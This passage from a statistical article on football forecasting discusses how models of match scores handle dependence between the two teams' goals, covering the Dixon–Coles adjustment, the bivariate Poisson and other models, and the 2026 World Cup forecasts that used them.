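This design favours treating the two teams' goals as independent. When Portugal beat Hungary 3-0 at EURO 2020, one row recorded Portugal's three goals and another Hungary's zero. Because the two numbers are in separate rows, the algorithms cannot learn any link between them beyond what the inputs explain. A forest also predicts only an average, not a distribution. *Prediction of the FIFA World Cup 2018* treats this average as the mean of a Poisson distribution. Forests can predict wins, draws and losses directly, but simulating exact scores then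 requires a second forest for goals.

The usual tests give forecasters little reason to look further into dependence. Groll and colleagues calculated the errors in each team's goals and in the goal difference from the expected values alone, so a dependence parameter could not have changed them. Their other measures use only the result (win, draw or loss). Cutting the inputs from 21 to eight improved the penalised regression's RPS from 0.2058 to 0.2028. That improvement is about 20 times the gain from knowing a true ρ of −0.1 in the worked match.

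A sample of only 195 matches, from five European Championships, would give ρ a standard error of about 0.09. *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) describes independence, given the teams' abilities or other inputs, as "the simplest case", and with so few matches it is also a sensible assumption.

### Adding dependence to finished predictions

A forecaster can keep the predicted means and estimate the dependence separately. For the Dixon–Coles adjustment, this means choosing the ρ that maximises

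Σ₀₀ log(1 − λμρ) + Σ₁₀ log(1 + μρ) + Σ₀₁ log(1 + λρ) + Σ₁₁ log(1 − ρ)

Each sum covers the matches that ended with the score in its label and uses the λ and μ predicted for each match. All other scores drop out because their probabilities do not depend on ρ. The adjustment leaves both means unchanged, so the algorithm does not need retraining.

The predictions should be for matches that the algorithm did not train on. A flexible algorithm partly memorises its training data, so it predicts too few goals for matches that ended 0-0. This makes the predicted probability of those draws too high, which can hide a real surplus of goalless draws. Shelopugin and Sirotkin avoided this problem by estimating ρ on held-out matches.

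To include a shared component with mean λ0, the program has to subtract λ0 from both predictions before drawing the three counts. If the predictions are 1.9 and 0.7 and λ0 is 0.1, the separate parts should have means of 1.8 and 0.6, which raises the draw probability from 21.1% to 21.9%. If the program adds the shared goals without subtracting λ0, the teams' means rise to 2.0 and 0.8, but the draw probability stays at 21.1% because the shared goals cancel in the goal difference.

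The conditional model needs its mean-based form here. With φ = −0.1, the away team's scoring rate is 0.84 if the home team doesn't score and 0.76 if it scores once, but the average rate over all possible home scores is still 0.7.

### What the 2026 World Cup forecasts did

Andreas Groll, Gunther Schauberger, Achim Zeileis and five colleagues used the two-stage design with a random forest as the learning algorithm. Zeileis (2026) writes in *Football meets machine learning* that the score probabilities come from a bivariate Poisson distribution "assuming independence", which means the shared component is zero. The researchers also assumed independence when estimating teams' strengths from past matches.

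The published figures agree. For the opening match, Zeileis (2026), in *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning*, gives Mexico 1.9 expected goals and South Africa 0.7, with probabilities of 65% for a Mexican win, 21% for a draw and 14% for a South African win. Under independence, the probability of a draw is

e^(−(λ+μ)) × Σ (λμ)^k / (k!)² = 0.0743 × 2.843 = 0.211

where k is the number of goals each team scores. The wins come out at 65.9% and 13.0%, and rounding in the two means can explain the small differences. A shared component of 0.1 would fit badly, since no means that round to 1.9 and 0.7 would then give South Africa more than a 13.3% chance of winning. One of 0.02 would be invisible in these figures, but the team's description rules it out.

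Reade describes his method as a variant of Dixon and Coles's. He estimates attack and defence strengths from matches since January 2023, between 36 and 100 per team, then draws each team's goals from its own Poisson distribution. He mentions no correction for low scores, so he seems to keep Dixon and Coles's regression but leave out ρ, the parameter that makes this correction. In his example, England average 2.1 goals to Ghana's 0.6 and win about 71% of the time. Independent Poisson distributions with means that round to these values give England a 70% to 75% chance of winning, so the example is too imprecise to confirm that he left ρ out.

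Silver Bulletin models dependence through its score matrix, a negative binomial distribution "with a correlation term". Its rating system, PELE, first projects the total expected goals and then divides them between the teams, but this step does not link the scores because it divides averages. Nate Silver, who built the system, argues that the Poisson distribution gives too few draws, especially 0-0, and too few very one-sided results. He attributes this to teams reacting to the score, and to goalless matches getting even tighter towards the end.

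He does not publish the sign or size of the correlation, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the correlation and how much from the negative binomial distribution. In league football, overdispersion mostly disappears once a model accounts for the teams' strengths. More of it may remain in international football, where team ratings are based on fewer matches.

PELE also allows for incentives in the last round of group matches. It lowers the expected total by one goal if a draw would put both teams through, and raises it by one if both need a win. In the worked match, lowering the total from 2.8 to 1.8 goals, split in the same ratio, would raise the draw probability from 24.7% to 32.5%. This increase is over three times the effect of a ρ of −0.1, and it requires no dependence parameter.

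The ACE Laboratory, a research group, averaged the expected goals from three learning algorithms and then applied the Dixon–Coles adjustment. It says the adjustment corrects a shortage of low scores such as 0-0, 1-0 and 1-1, but any ρ that makes 0-0 and 1-1 more likely makes 1-0 less likely. The group trained the algorithms on about 9,600 international matches. Estimating ρ from that many held-out matches would give a standard error of only about 0.012. Freie Universität Berlin's *Media Coverage of the FIFA World Cup 2026 Prediction Project* describes a combination of Elo ratings, a Dixon–Coles model and random forests.

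The Elo-based papers mostly assume that the two teams' goals are independent. *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* (2026) makes this assumption, using Maher's Poisson model with Elo ratings to simulate the group stages of five World Cups, including 2026. Rezaei and Samadi also assume independence. Their formulas treat the first-named team as the home side even on neutral ground, so they average the forecasts for the two possible team orders.

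However, their published tables are inconsistent. One version of their model gives the United States chances of 15.3%, 11.5% and 7.8% of winning its three group matches, so it would win at least one in only 31% of runs. Yet the same version gives it a 66% chance of advancing from the group. The two tables probably come from different match forecasts.

| Forecast | Link between the scores | Runs | Spain's title chance |
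|---|---|---|---|
| Zeileis and colleagues | None | 100,000 | 14.5% |
| Economics Observatory | None described | 10,000 | 12% |
| Silver Bulletin | Correlation term | 100,000 | – |
| Rezaei and Samadi | None | 5,000 | 16.5% or 16.6% |
| ACE Laboratory | Dixon–Coles | 20,000 | 14.3% |
| Freie Universität Berlin | Dixon–Coles in one component | 100,000 | about 13% |

Spain won the tournament and Argentina finished second (*Economic resources, sporting efficiency and uncertainty*, 2026). The identity of one champion is almost no evidence of which treatment of dependence was best. Even the scores of all 104 matches would be too few, since detecting a ρ of −0.1 takes about 2,400 matches.

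### What each model costs

The table compares each model with independent Poisson goals. "Marginals kept" means adding the dependence leaves the distribution of each team's goals unchanged. "Simple mean" means a short formula gives each team's expected goals. The copula model uses a Frank copula, and the Sarmanov model uses fixed adjustment functions of the same form for both teams.

| Model | Extra parameters | Sign of correlation | Marginals kept | Simple mean | Teams treated alike | Sampling |
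|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 0 | Zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two draws |
| Bivariate Poisson | 1 | Positive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three draws |
| Bivariate Poisson with extra draws | 2 or more | Either | No | Yes | Yes | Choose the source, then draw |
| Dixon–Coles | 1 | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two draws, sometimes a redraw |
| Sarmanov | 1 | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes | From the matrix |
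| Conditional Poisson | 1 | Either | First team's only | Yes | No | One draw, then the other |
| Nested Poisson | 1 per team | Either | Stronger team's only | Yes | No | Stronger team, then weaker |
| Mar-Co | 1 | Either | No | No | Yes | Choose the order, then two draws |
| Poisson in both directions | 1 | Negative | No | No | Yes | From the matrix |
| Copula | 1 | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two linked random numbers, turned into goals |
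| Linked random effects | 3 | Either | No | Yes | If the variances are equal | Two effects, then two draws |
| Rates that react to the score | About 12 | Either | No | No | Optional | Goal by goal |

For two-stage forecasts, a simple formula for the mean matters most. Without one, the program has to search for parameters that reproduce the algorithm's two predictions, and for a World Cup it has to repeat the search for all 1,128 pairings.
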